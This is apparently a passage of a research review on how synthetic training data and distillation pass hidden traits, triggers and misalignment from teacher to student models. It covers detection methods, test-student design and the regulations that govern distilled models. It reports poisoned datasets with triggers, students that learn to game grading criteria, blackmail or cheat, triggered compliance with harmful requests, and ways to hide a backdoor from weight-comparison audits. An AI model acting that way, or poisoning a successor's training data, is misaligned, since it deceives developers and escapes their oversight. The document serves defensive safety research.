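Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The constants a and c set how strongly the penalty discourages using the task and the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 matching clean lists gives 0.76. These are close to the measured 0% and 72.0%, but Clarke and colleagues chose the constants for illustration, so the match does not test the explanation. The formula also fails to account for a Gemma model that learned to answer in German from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, because it keeps L at about 0.03 or below when there is no clean data.

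A second experiment produced misalignment. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading criteria on small tasks. Each came with an inoculation prompt, which is a request for the bad behavior, placed in the system prompt during training so that the model will associate the behavior with that prompt and behave well without it. The clean examples were Qwen3-8B's own answers to similar tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."

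After training on poisoned examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to general questions 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was higher, at 15.7%, when only a fifth of the training set was poisoned and the rest was clean. Every training set had 970 examples, so the mixed set had far fewer poisoned ones. The rate was 4.5% under the normal assistant prompt, but 9.5% under a new system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt. Clarke and colleagues report the highest rate each run reached, so a model from the end of training might have a lower rate.

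The result depended on what made up the other four-fifths of the data:

| Clean data mixed with the poisoned examples | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| The model's own answers to similar tasks | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.0% |
| None (poisoned examples only) | 6.7% |

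The effect can occur without a teacher. After training on 600 examples in which "Michael" asks for a bird and gets an outdated bird name from Audubon, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to prompts that mentioned Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with bird names still in use raised this to 71.9%, though the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A small image classifier behaved similarly.

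Adding clean data often weakens a trait. Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that subliminal transfer nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. In the German experiment, dilution strengthened the trait only when something in the prompt distinguished the poisoned examples from the clean ones. Once Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the prompts, German answers fell to zero in all nine settings they tried.

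A dataset that seems safe on its own may therefore be unsafe in a mixture. In the misalignment experiment, a developer who trained a model on the poisoned examples would have found it almost as well behaved as the original. The clean examples would have passed the same check. Even a model trained on the mixture would have looked normal unless someone tested it with the inoculation prompt or a similar one.

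Real pipelines have features that could act as triggers. Clarke and colleagues describe a student that learns from several specialized teachers, one of which has an unnoticed fault. That teacher's subject could become the trigger, while the other teachers supply the clean contrast. The researchers suggest removing templates and tags that reveal which model wrote an example, but they have not tested this. They also did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models, and they constructed all the poisoned data themselves.

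### Screening data with persona directions

Some methods look for a dataset's effect in a model's activations instead of in text. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed one that uses persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that correspond to traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a typical way to compute a persona vector. The model answers 30 questions under each of ten system prompts, five written to elicit the trait and five to elicit its opposite. The vector is the difference between the average activations under the two sets of prompts, much like the refusal vector that Konig and colleagues used.

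To screen a dataset, the developer runs its examples through the model before training and measures how far the resulting activations point in that direction. A large value suggests that training will strengthen the trait. The method requires access to the model's weights and a list of traits chosen beforehand.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tested the method on their false facts, using eight traits. The false data scored higher than matched true data for hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, so the method detected a problem that the content filters had missed.

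But the scores did not show how much harm the data would do. The researchers wrote two false datasets for each of 12 facts. One came from instructions to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false, and the other described a world in which it was true. Training on the second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, presumably because it was more believable to the student. Yet the two kinds scored about the same on every trait. A developer who rejected every high-scoring dataset would therefore reject both kinds, and the scores would not help a developer choose between them.

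### Recovering the prompt behind a dataset

Hu and colleagues developed a method that does not need a list of traits. It looks for a system prompt that would make the original model likely to write the dataset. If a teacher wrote the data under some prompt s*, the average loss of the same model under another prompt s is

loss(s) = constant + KL(model under s* ‖ model under s)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two prompts give the same probabilities and positive otherwise, so no prompt can fit the data better than the one that produced it. This result is exact only for unlimited, unfiltered data.

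Searching directly through possible prompts is very hard. The method, called SALVE, first trains a "soft prompt" of 128 vectors that replace the system prompt's words, while the model's weights stay fixed. It then prompts the model to repeat its system prompt in words. The answer is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time, keeping the sentences that best fit the data.

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on number lists from each of four teacher models, which were prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles and owls respectively. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One prompt recovered from the cat data describes an assistant "with a profound love for cats." An earlier method that also puts a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17 runs, and seven other prompt-search methods succeeded in none. On average, SALVE's prompts closed about three-quarters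 of the gap in loss between Qwen's default prompt and the teacher's actual prompt.

SALVE also worked on real text. Hu and colleagues used logit-linear selection to pick 25,000 pairs of answers that would make a model sycophantic or misaligned, then ran SALVE three times with each of five models. A separate language model read each recovered prompt and guessed five times how training would change behavior. For almost all of the five models, at least one of the three prompts led to mostly correct guesses. When the pairs were chosen at random, the language model almost never guessed the trait.

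That control measures false alarms only for sycophancy and misalignment. A developer who does not know what to expect would also worry about prompts that suggest some other fault. SALVE can add invented details, such as the judgments about carbohydrates in one prompt from the sycophancy data. Hu and colleagues studied only datasets built to carry a trait, so the rate of misleading prompts on ordinary training data is unknown. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda report in *GhostBusters* that another method, GradDiff, identifies the trait planted in phantom-transfer data without supervision.

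Whether a student acquires a trait that SALVE finds in the data can depend on how the student is trained. Llama models barely acquired the animal preferences under standard training, but SALVE still recovered those preferences from their data. The same models did acquire the preferences when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the system prompt during both training and testing, so SALVE's finding was not exactly a false alarm.

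Developers would need to run SALVE on the final training mixture, since a dataset's effect can depend on the data it is mixed with. Hu and colleagues recovered traits from mixtures of biased and unrelated data. But they caution that one prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent effect, and a hidden rule may not be prominent. For example, the lists that taught Qwen3-8B to answer Michael in German made up less than 5% of its training data.

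## Training a test student on the data

A developer can find out what training on a dataset does by training a test student, a model that exists only for this purpose. Inspecting the dataset only gives a prediction, and training adds up traces that are too thinly spread for a reader to notice. Privacy researchers already use this method. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) tests whether synthetic text leaks records from its generator's training data. It fine-tunes a separate model on the text and checks whether that model gives a record planted in the generator's training data a higher probability than a similar record that was left out.

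### Designing the test

The test student should have the same base model and training recipe that the developer plans to use, because transfer depends on both. Small details of the recipe can matter. When Nief and colleagues replaced "Qwen" with "Claude" in the system prompt for both training and testing, the highest rate at which their students named wolves rose from 50.4% to 75.8%.

The developer also needs a control student, trained on the same prompts with answers from a trusted model. The prompts must match because, as Dixit concluded, they also affect which traits a student acquires. In most experiments, the trusted model is the teacher without its trait. A real developer has no such copy and must use another model, which introduces other differences. Dong and colleagues found that number lists from a Qwen model with no added trait shifted the preferences of students from other model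 families. Several controls, each trained on a different trusted model's answers, would show how large such harmless shifts are. If the trusted model has the same fault as the teacher, the comparison will not reveal it, so the developer should also check the test student's own failure rate.

The tests should cover the dataset's subject and situations far from it where the student has to use its own judgment, such as the ambiguous instructions that exposed the deletion bias. Training on the number lists from Dong and colleagues' "evil" teacher made students give many more unsafe answers to open questions. But the students were about as likely as before to begin with a refusal when given harmful requests from HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, so a developer who tested only refusals would have passed them. If reinforcement learning will follow, the developer should test again afterward, because the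 students in the number-puzzle experiment hardly cheated before that stage.

### How many students and how many prompts

Suppose the control fails on 2% of prompts and the developer wants to notice if the test student fails on 5%. For two finished models, the number of prompts that each needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)² ≈ 585

Here p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.05. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

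This is enough if the developer will release the very student it tested. A claim about the dataset also covers students that nobody has trained yet, and these can differ a lot from one random seed to the next. Medical researchers have the same problem when they assign a treatment to whole communities instead of individuals. A trial in rural Ethiopia, *Effect of household water treatment with chlorine on diarrhea among children*, used a formula from Hayes and Bennett (1999) for the number of groups needed. Adapted to failure rates, with students in place of communities, it gives the number of students to train on each dataset:

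c = 1 + (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀)/m + p₁(1 − p₁)/m + k²(p₀² + p₁²)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Detecting a difference between two groups of students with average failure rates of 2% and 5% takes about 1 + 585/m + 25k² students per group, at 80% power and a two-sided 5% significance level. Here m is the number of prompts each student answers, and k is the standard deviation of failure rates between students in a group divided by the group's average rate.

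In earlier experiments, k was about 0.06 for the Gemma students that became less safe after training on o1-mini's answers, 0.2 for the Nemotron students that learned blackmail from Gemma, and 0.72 for the students with the deletion bias.

| Variation between students (k) | Students per dataset, 100 prompts each | 1,000 prompts each | 10,000 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
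| 0.72 | 20 | 15 | 15 |

When students vary a lot, extra prompts soon stop helping. *Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* gives the design effect as D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size (here, the number of prompts per student) and ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between groups (here, students). If failure rates average 5% and their coefficient of variation between students, k, is 0.72, ρ is about 0.027, so D is about 28 for 1,000 prompts. A thousand answers from one student therefore give about as much information about the dataset as single answers from 35 separately trained students.

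These values of k come from behaviors that were much more common than 5%, and the variation could be larger or smaller for rare ones. The calculation also assumes that the developer tests for only one fault. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the dataset is harmless. Correcting for this takes nearly twice as many prompts.

Nief and colleagues found that the seed used to generate the data affected transfer much more than the training seed did. If a developer tests one batch of data and then has the teacher write a new batch for the real run, the result may not hold for the new batch. Some of the repeated runs should therefore use freshly generated data.

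### Why small pilot runs can mislead

Training the test student on a small sample of the dataset could save money, but a study published by Dong and colleagues in August 2026 shows why it is risky. They gave Qwen2.5-7B teachers a favorite animal or plant, had them write lists of numbers, and varied how many lists each student was trained on. Each student had a control trained on the same number of lists from a teacher without the preference. The main results are averages over three seeds.

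A preference counted as identified if the teacher's favorite gained more, relative to the control, than any of 15 alternatives. The test identified 2 of 16 animal preferences with 1,000 lists and 14 with 40,000. For plants, it identified 2 of 16 with 10,000 lists and 11 with 100,000. With small samples, students often came to prefer a related answer instead, such as lions when the teacher loved tigers, or whales when it loved dolphins.

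Unsafe behavior also increased with the amount of data. Language-model judges marked 2.0% of the control's answers as unsafe, compared with 10.7% after training on 10,000 lists from the "evil" teacher, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000. A developer who trained a test student on only 10,000 lists could have seen the problem but would have underestimated how unsafe a student trained on more of the data would be.

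Some effects are barely detectable in a small pilot but much larger with more data. Dong and colleagues measured how much the log-probability of the teacher's favorite increased over that of the alternatives, relative to the control. For plants at LoRA rank 16, the increase was 0.34 with 10,000 lists and 5.90 with 40,000, whereas linear scaling from the smaller dataset would have predicted 1.36.

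Training longer on the small sample does not make up for its size. In one comparison, every student trained for 18,750 steps, or about 30 passes through 10,000 lists and five through 60,000. The students fitted the number task about equally well, but the preference measure reached 2.0 with the smaller set and 7.4 with the larger. Only new lists add information about the teacher's slightly altered probabilities, because each one is another sample of them.

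More data did not always strengthen the effect. When the teachers wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, the animal preference was clear after 1,000 examples and about as strong after 4,000. When they answered general instructions, the preference grew moderately over the same range. A pilot on ordinary text may therefore be more informative than one on numbers, though many real datasets are far larger than 4,000 examples.

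Small samples were also less reliable when teachers had more than one trait. Some teachers had both a favorite animal and a favorite plant, and their students showed the preference mentioned second in the teacher's prompt only weakly until the dataset grew. A developer might therefore find one trait in a pilot and miss another that appears only in the full run.

Dong and colleagues gave all their teachers these traits on purpose and trained most students with LoRA, so the amounts of data may not apply to traits that arise by accident. Training test students on several sample sizes, including the full dataset, would still be sensible. If the difference from the control grows with sample size, the developer should expect a larger effect in the full run. A difference near zero in a small pilot is only weak evidence that the full dataset is safe.

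### Carrying the result to another model

Training several full-size students is too expensive for the largest models. A smaller model from the same family could be a poor substitute. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, lists that gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model a strong preference for cats had almost no effect on four other sizes of Qwen. Training a LoRA adapter on the intended base model is probably a better way to save money. It costs less than training all the weights and often strengthens transfer, though the developer would need to try several ranks.

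A test student from a different model family can also show no sign of a trait on a small dataset but acquire it from a larger one. Dong and colleagues instructed a Qwen teacher to identify as another company's model and trained Gemma students on its number lists. The students ranked Llama or Mistral first as their own identity only with at least 50,000 lists, and Claude or GPT only with 100,000.

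Research on ordinary data quality gives another reason to be cautious about test students. Developers routinely choose pretraining data by training a small model on each candidate dataset. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 ways of preparing data. Rankings based on a 125-million-parameter model trained at a standard learning rate often differed greatly from those based on a carefully tuned billion-parameter model. A slight increase in the small model's learning rate also reversed the order of two versions of one dataset.

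The explanation of Wang and colleagues starts from a single training step with learning rate η, which changes the loss on test data by roughly

−η gₜ · g + (η²/2) gᵀHg

where g and gₜ are the gradients on the training and test data, and H describes the curvature of the test loss. At a very low learning rate, only the first term matters, and it depends on how well the two gradients align. At ordinary rates, the second term can reverse the ranking. When the small model trained at a much lower rate, the rank correlation with the larger model rose above 0.95.

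This result is about text prediction, not safety. A student trained at such a low rate would probably not change enough for a trait to appear in its sampled answers. Instead, a tester could compare the probabilities the student gives to good and bad answers, but nobody seems to have checked whether those comparisons carry over to larger models.

A test result for one dataset may not hold for the mixture that dataset goes into, because clean data can activate a trait that poisoned data alone does not produce. The final test student should therefore train on the full mixture.

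### Students that start from random weights

The students so far all started from a base model's weights. A student that starts from random weights can get its abilities only from its training. The evidence for judging a teacher by its behavior is stronger for students of this kind.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, further training meant to remove an ability from a model. Standard unlearning mostly suppresses the ability, so a little fine-tuning brings it back. For their language experiment, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then set out to remove its Korean.

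The researchers first trained two students, the bilingual model and a randomly initialized one, to imitate a teacher that had never been trained on Korean. Both came to match the teacher's outputs almost perfectly on English and Korean text. When the researchers then fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly, while the randomly initialized one learned it about as slowly as the teacher. Two models can therefore behave the same and still differ in a latent ability, and imitating a clean teacher does not remove an ability the student already has.

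In the next experiment, the teacher was a bilingual model whose Korean had been suppressed by unlearning. A student that started from random weights and imitated this teacher learned Korean much more slowly than the teacher relearned it, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained without Korean. This indicates that most of the suppressed ability did not transfer to the student. The results were similar for multiplication and division.

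This is the best evidence that a student can inherit a teacher's visible behavior without its hidden abilities. It also fits the derivation for a single training step, which gives no guarantee of transfer when teacher and student start from different weights. But it covers a favorable case. The teacher's Korean was suppressed on the same kind of text that the student trained on, so no trigger outside the training data could bring it back. Learning a language also takes a lot of information, and a student might pick up a simple preference or a readiness to cheat from much less.

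The result also depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. For arithmetic, the best method left the teacher with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. Another method left it with 62% and 6.8%, and distilling from that teacher gave less protection. *DUET* (2026) reports that when aggressive unlearning damaged the teacher, its student lost general knowledge and still did not unlearn effectively.

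Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly damaging the suppressed model's weights and repairing them by distillation. In the small experiments, the strongest version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute. They then tried to remove dangerous biological and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B by shrinking all its weights by a quarter before distillation. The model became more resistant to relearning but scored 4.88% lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower score to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as was used in the original pretraining.

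Most student models trained on generated data start from a capable base model, so these results don't apply to them directly. The results are more relevant to a new model pretrained largely on synthetic text.

### What the student's evaluation can miss

A developer who tests the student instead of the teacher is evaluating the right model, but the test still covers only the situations that someone thought to include. If the student gives a thousand clean answers, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.3%, the same as for a teacher. The students with the French rule would have passed a test without female names, no matter how many seeds the developer trained.

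One advantage of a test student is that the developer has its weights from before and after training. Comparing them can reveal a change even if the developer has no prompt that triggers the changed behavior.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in their activations at each of the first five tokens. They then translated this difference into words and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate its effect. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts to the models identified the general aim of the training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent limited to chat succeeded for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The first agent got most of the details right for 30% of the models, and the chat-only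 agent for 1%. One of the 33 was a student that had learned to love cats from number lists, and the first agent identified this preference without sending any prompts.

Amjith and colleagues looked at the students' weights instead, using the same word ranking that had put "disgusting" first for students of teachers that hated something. They tested 30 students whose teachers had a favorite animal or color. The favorite ranked first among the 12,688 words for 24 of these students and in the top ten for all 30. Most of the other six had teachers that favored cats, and their top word was "kitten". Among 30 possible favorites, this method ranked the right one first for 25 students, compared with 17 for the best method based on the students' answers.

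Some word ranks first for any student, even one whose update is harmless, so the tester also needs harmless updates for comparison. Amjith and colleagues used ten students of neutral teachers as the baseline and could distinguish 54 students with a trait from them almost perfectly. The traits were simple concepts, and nearly all the results come from one model trained with LoRA.

Comparing weights can also expose triggered behavior. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes training five hidden behaviors into Qwen3.5-4B, such as mentioning whales when the prompt is about classical music. In the whale models, only about a fifth of the training examples showed the behavior. The paper's best method finds the main directions of the weight change and estimates which words each direction would make the model more likely to write. In 11 of 12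 settings, its top ten words included one related to the behavior. This is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to recognize the important word among the others in each list.

Some comparisons fail if an attacker interferes with training. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized one model for giving whale words any probability on ordinary prompts, and the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 8,582nd in a method that compares output probabilities. Rearranging the model's internal units prevents the weight comparison from detecting a change. Someone who only supplies data cannot do either, because the developer runs the training.

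This comparison also needs the control student. One of the five models complied with harmful requests when it saw a trigger, and the comparison ranked words about refusal highly. But those words also ranked highly for a control that had learned to refuse with or without the trigger, so they were evidence that training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could bypass them.

Another of their methods looks for words that the trained weights have learned to respond to. It ranked the trigger first or second when the hidden behavior did not dominate the training data. But it ranked the trigger just as high in the control, which was trained on the same prompts, so a high rank does not prove there is a backdoor. The ranking still gives the tester a short list of words to try in prompts, which could fill part of the gap in coverage.

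Activation comparisons work less well on varied data. When Minder and colleagues mixed the narrow training data with an equal amount of ordinary web text, their agents could no longer reliably identify even the general aim of the training. Broad chat training left little or no readable trace. A developer would therefore get the clearest results by testing each narrow dataset separately, but would miss any trait that appears only when the datasets are combined.

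## What developers and laws require before synthetic data or distilled models are released

No major AI law or company safety framework appears to require developers to train a test student on a synthetic dataset before releasing it. The rules for distilled models depend mostly on the student's capability or the computing power used to train it, so a student that is smaller and weaker than its teacher tends to get lighter checks. Lighter checks make sense for dangers that depend on ability, such as help with building a weapon, but a weaker student can still be more inclined to misbehave than its teacher.

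### What comes with a dataset

The developers of Olmo 3 published unusually full documentation that named the teacher models that wrote the answers, described the filters, and reported safety results for the finished Olmo models. Because the Olmo models are students trained on the dataset, these results also serve as a test of it, but only for one training recipe. Without a control student, the results can't show which traits came from the teachers. Google DeepMind's later experiment with Olmo's prompts supplied part of that comparison.

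NVIDIA's 2025 Llama-Nemotron post-training dataset labels each example with the model that generated it. If one of those models proves faulty, a user can drop its examples, or train another model on them alone to see their effect. The dataset's card makes users responsible for checking that the data suits their purpose.

For others to repeat a teacher's safety tests, a card would need to give the teacher's exact version, the generation prompt and the sampling settings. The teacher's name is not enough, because a company may update a model without renaming it, and a system prompt can change a model's behavior, as the owl experiment showed.

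Knowing how many examples each filter removed, and why, would also help. For example, a publisher who removed examples of o4-mini cheating from the number-puzzle data without saying so would also remove the evidence that the teacher sometimes cheats.

### What comes with a distilled model

In January 2025, DeepSeek released six distilled models alongside R1. It had made them by supervised fine-tuning of Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. DeepSeek's paper compares the six on mathematics, programming and science questions, but that comparison includes no safety tests. Anyone who relied on R1's safety results would be using tests of one model to judge six others of different sizes and from two model families.

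OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss models more thoroughly before releasing them in August 2025. It ran its dangerous-capability tests on the larger model itself and also fine-tuned a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, since anyone who downloads the weights could do the same. Google trained Gemma 3, released in March 2025, to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities, and Google's report on it includes safety tests of the Gemma models themselves.

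### A commercial distillation service

Some companies now sell distillation as a product. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* describes one, in early access, for customers who want a cheaper model for a particular task. The customer uploads up to 50,000 prompts without answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro writes up to five responses to each prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash trains on those responses and the reasoning that led to them.

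Google Cloud recommends testing the student on prompts that were not in the training set. The customer compares the student's answers with those of the original Gemini 2.5 Flash to measure improvement, and with those of its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see how closely the student approximates the teacher's reasoning. The instructions include no safety test, and a student that had copied an unwanted behavior from its teacher would, if anything, score better for closeness.

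The teacher generates answers and the student trains on them in a single request. Each new training run requires the teacher to generate its answers again. The instructions describe no step where the customer could read or filter the answers before training, so the customer depends on Google's evaluation of the teacher and on any tests of the finished student.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the teacher in Google DeepMind's experiment, where training on its answers left Gemini 3 Flash with a tendency to blackmail. The service may well carry less risk. The experiment's student was a pretrained model with no assistant training, whereas the service's student, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is a finished assistant, and most customers will supply prompts about one narrow subject. A customer could check this with little extra work by adding safety prompts to the recommended comparison with the original Flash, which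 already provides a baseline, and running them under the system prompt the product will use.

### Permission to train on outputs

Developers' terms for training on their models' outputs mostly protect the developers' own business. OpenAI forbids customers from using outputs to develop competing models. The Stanford group behind Alpaca cited this rule in 2023 when it limited its model to research. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid training competing models.

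Other developers allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and said that others could distill it. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, lets developers train other models on Llama's outputs if the names of the models they distribute begin with "Llama". This rule is useful for safety because later users can see where a student's training data came from. None of these companies makes permission depend on a safety test of the student.

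Companies sometimes cite safety as a reason to stop unauthorized distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude on a large scale, and warned that the resulting models may lack Claude's safeguards. This concern, that a student would acquire the teacher's abilities without its good traits, is nearly the opposite of the worry about subliminal learning.

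### When a company's own framework calls for new tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, but it covers distilled models only if they have "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, a model distilled from a teacher below the High threshold "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that the distilled model's capability has increased significantly. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

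Under this footnote, the teacher's evaluation can replace the student's. The thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, so a new tendency to delete files or a fondness for goblins would not count as an increase in capability. OpenAI considers misalignment mainly once a model has reached the High threshold. The model then needs a safeguards report, in which OpenAI can argue, among other things, that the model consistently applies human values and has shown very few signs of deception or scheming.

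The footnote no longer covers students of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which is above High. A student of Astra would come under the framework's general rule, which covers any release that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks no existing safeguards report addresses. If Astra's own report already addressed those risks, a weaker student might need little beyond it.

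These rules may change, as OpenAI was reportedly revising the framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in the EU and California. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might circumvent oversight. That could include an unreleased teacher used only to write training data.

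Anthropic relies on periodic reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months on all its publicly deployed models and on some internal ones. Between reports, two events require a separate analysis:

- Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analyzed.
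- It determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any it has analyzed.

A small student of a Claude model would rarely meet either condition. It would appear in the next risk report, possibly months after its release. Anthropic may analyze similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The rules on risk reports don't specifically address distilled models, so Anthropic has to judge whether a student is similar enough to its teacher to be grouped with it. Anthropic also publishes system cards with new models, and these can include alignment tests of the student itself.

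Anthropic addresses the danger that one model will corrupt the next. Its list of misalignment risks includes AI systems inside AI companies that have the opportunity to manipulate how their successors are trained. It plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for problems, including training data "out of line with the public Constitution", the document that describes how Claude should behave. Its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 also treated poisoning future models' training data as one way a misaligned model could do lasting harm.

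Both documents mainly address deliberate interference by a model. A search of the logs might catch sabotage that left readable signs, but it would probably miss a trait that passes through ordinary-looking answers. The logs would be more useful after someone found a fault in a teacher model, because they could show which later models had trained on its outputs.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is also built around capability thresholds, so the company would have little reason to repeat the assessment for a student model less capable than its teacher.

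### Reference models under the EU's code

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) reports that the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that the code is adequate for this purpose.

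In some circumstances, a provider can use one model's assessment to reduce the work for another. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the conditions, which apply to each systemic risk separately. The model already assessed must be a "safe reference model":

- It was on the market before the code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
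- The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- The provider has no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or small increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk.
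- The provider knows of no difference between the models, including in their tendencies, that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The reference model doesn't have to be the new model's teacher, but a developer that distills its own large model could easily choose that model. This is harder if the teacher belongs to another company. The code assumes that a provider knows enough about its own models, and about any other model if it has the weights and all the other information needed for a full assessment. API access would rarely provide enough information, and downloading the weights might not either.

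According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, the provider doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterward for the risk in question. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can skip the updates that its most capable models would otherwise need every six months. The teacher's evaluation can therefore replace outside tests of the student, but the provider must still identify the risks, run its own evaluations, and justify its choice of reference model to the AI Office.

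The main weakness for distilled models is that a difference counts only if the provider knows about it or has reasonable grounds to suspect it. A provider can easily show that a smaller student has lower capability scores, but it will find few changes in the student's tendencies if it runs few tests.

Whether a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" also depends on the choice of benchmarks. The code requires "relevant" benchmarks but does not list them. For example, Gemma-2-2B, which is far too small for these rules to apply, was far less safe than o1-mini after training on o1-mini's answers. A benchmark of harmful requests would have ruled out "similarly safe or safer" status, but a test of advanced biology would probably have supported it, because Gemma-2-2B knows less.

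Samwald and colleagues also require a safety margin for uncertainty about the models. A regulator could argue that the published experiments on distillation justify a wider margin when the reference model is the teacher, though the conditions don't mention distillation.

The code makes an exception for models that were on the market before July 2025. They can serve as reference models without having gone through its full assessment, as long as the provider knows them well and has no reason to doubt them. A developer could therefore rely on an old teacher model that nobody had tested to the current standard.

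If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a hidden trigger, the provider has six months to find another reference or complete the full process for the new model. During that time, a student of the faulty teacher could remain on the market. The provider must also update its report within a reasonable time once it has grounds to believe its safety case no longer holds, so a serious discovery might require faster action.

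According to the Future of Life Institute edition, the code also requires providers to report how they trained a model and on what data. They must also report the model's use "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models", which would include using it as a teacher for other models. If further post-training materially changes a model's tendencies, the provider must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed version. If these reports are complete, the AI Office could trace which of a company's models were used to train which others.

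### New York's rule on distillation, and its removal

New York briefly had a law that explicitly covered distilled models. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) describes the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also applied to models trained from those by "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Knowledge distillation means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

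Hochul signed an amended version of New York's frontier AI law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendment removed the rule on distillation, along with the requirement for an annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

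The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model by its training compute alone, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The definition does not mention the compute a teacher model uses to generate the data. By contrast, recital 111 of the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute.

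A typical student model falls far below New York's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the threshold. Fine-tuning it on 10 billion tokens from a frontier teacher adds only about 5 × 10²⁰. The law would not apply to this student, regardless of its teacher's capabilities or either model's behavior.

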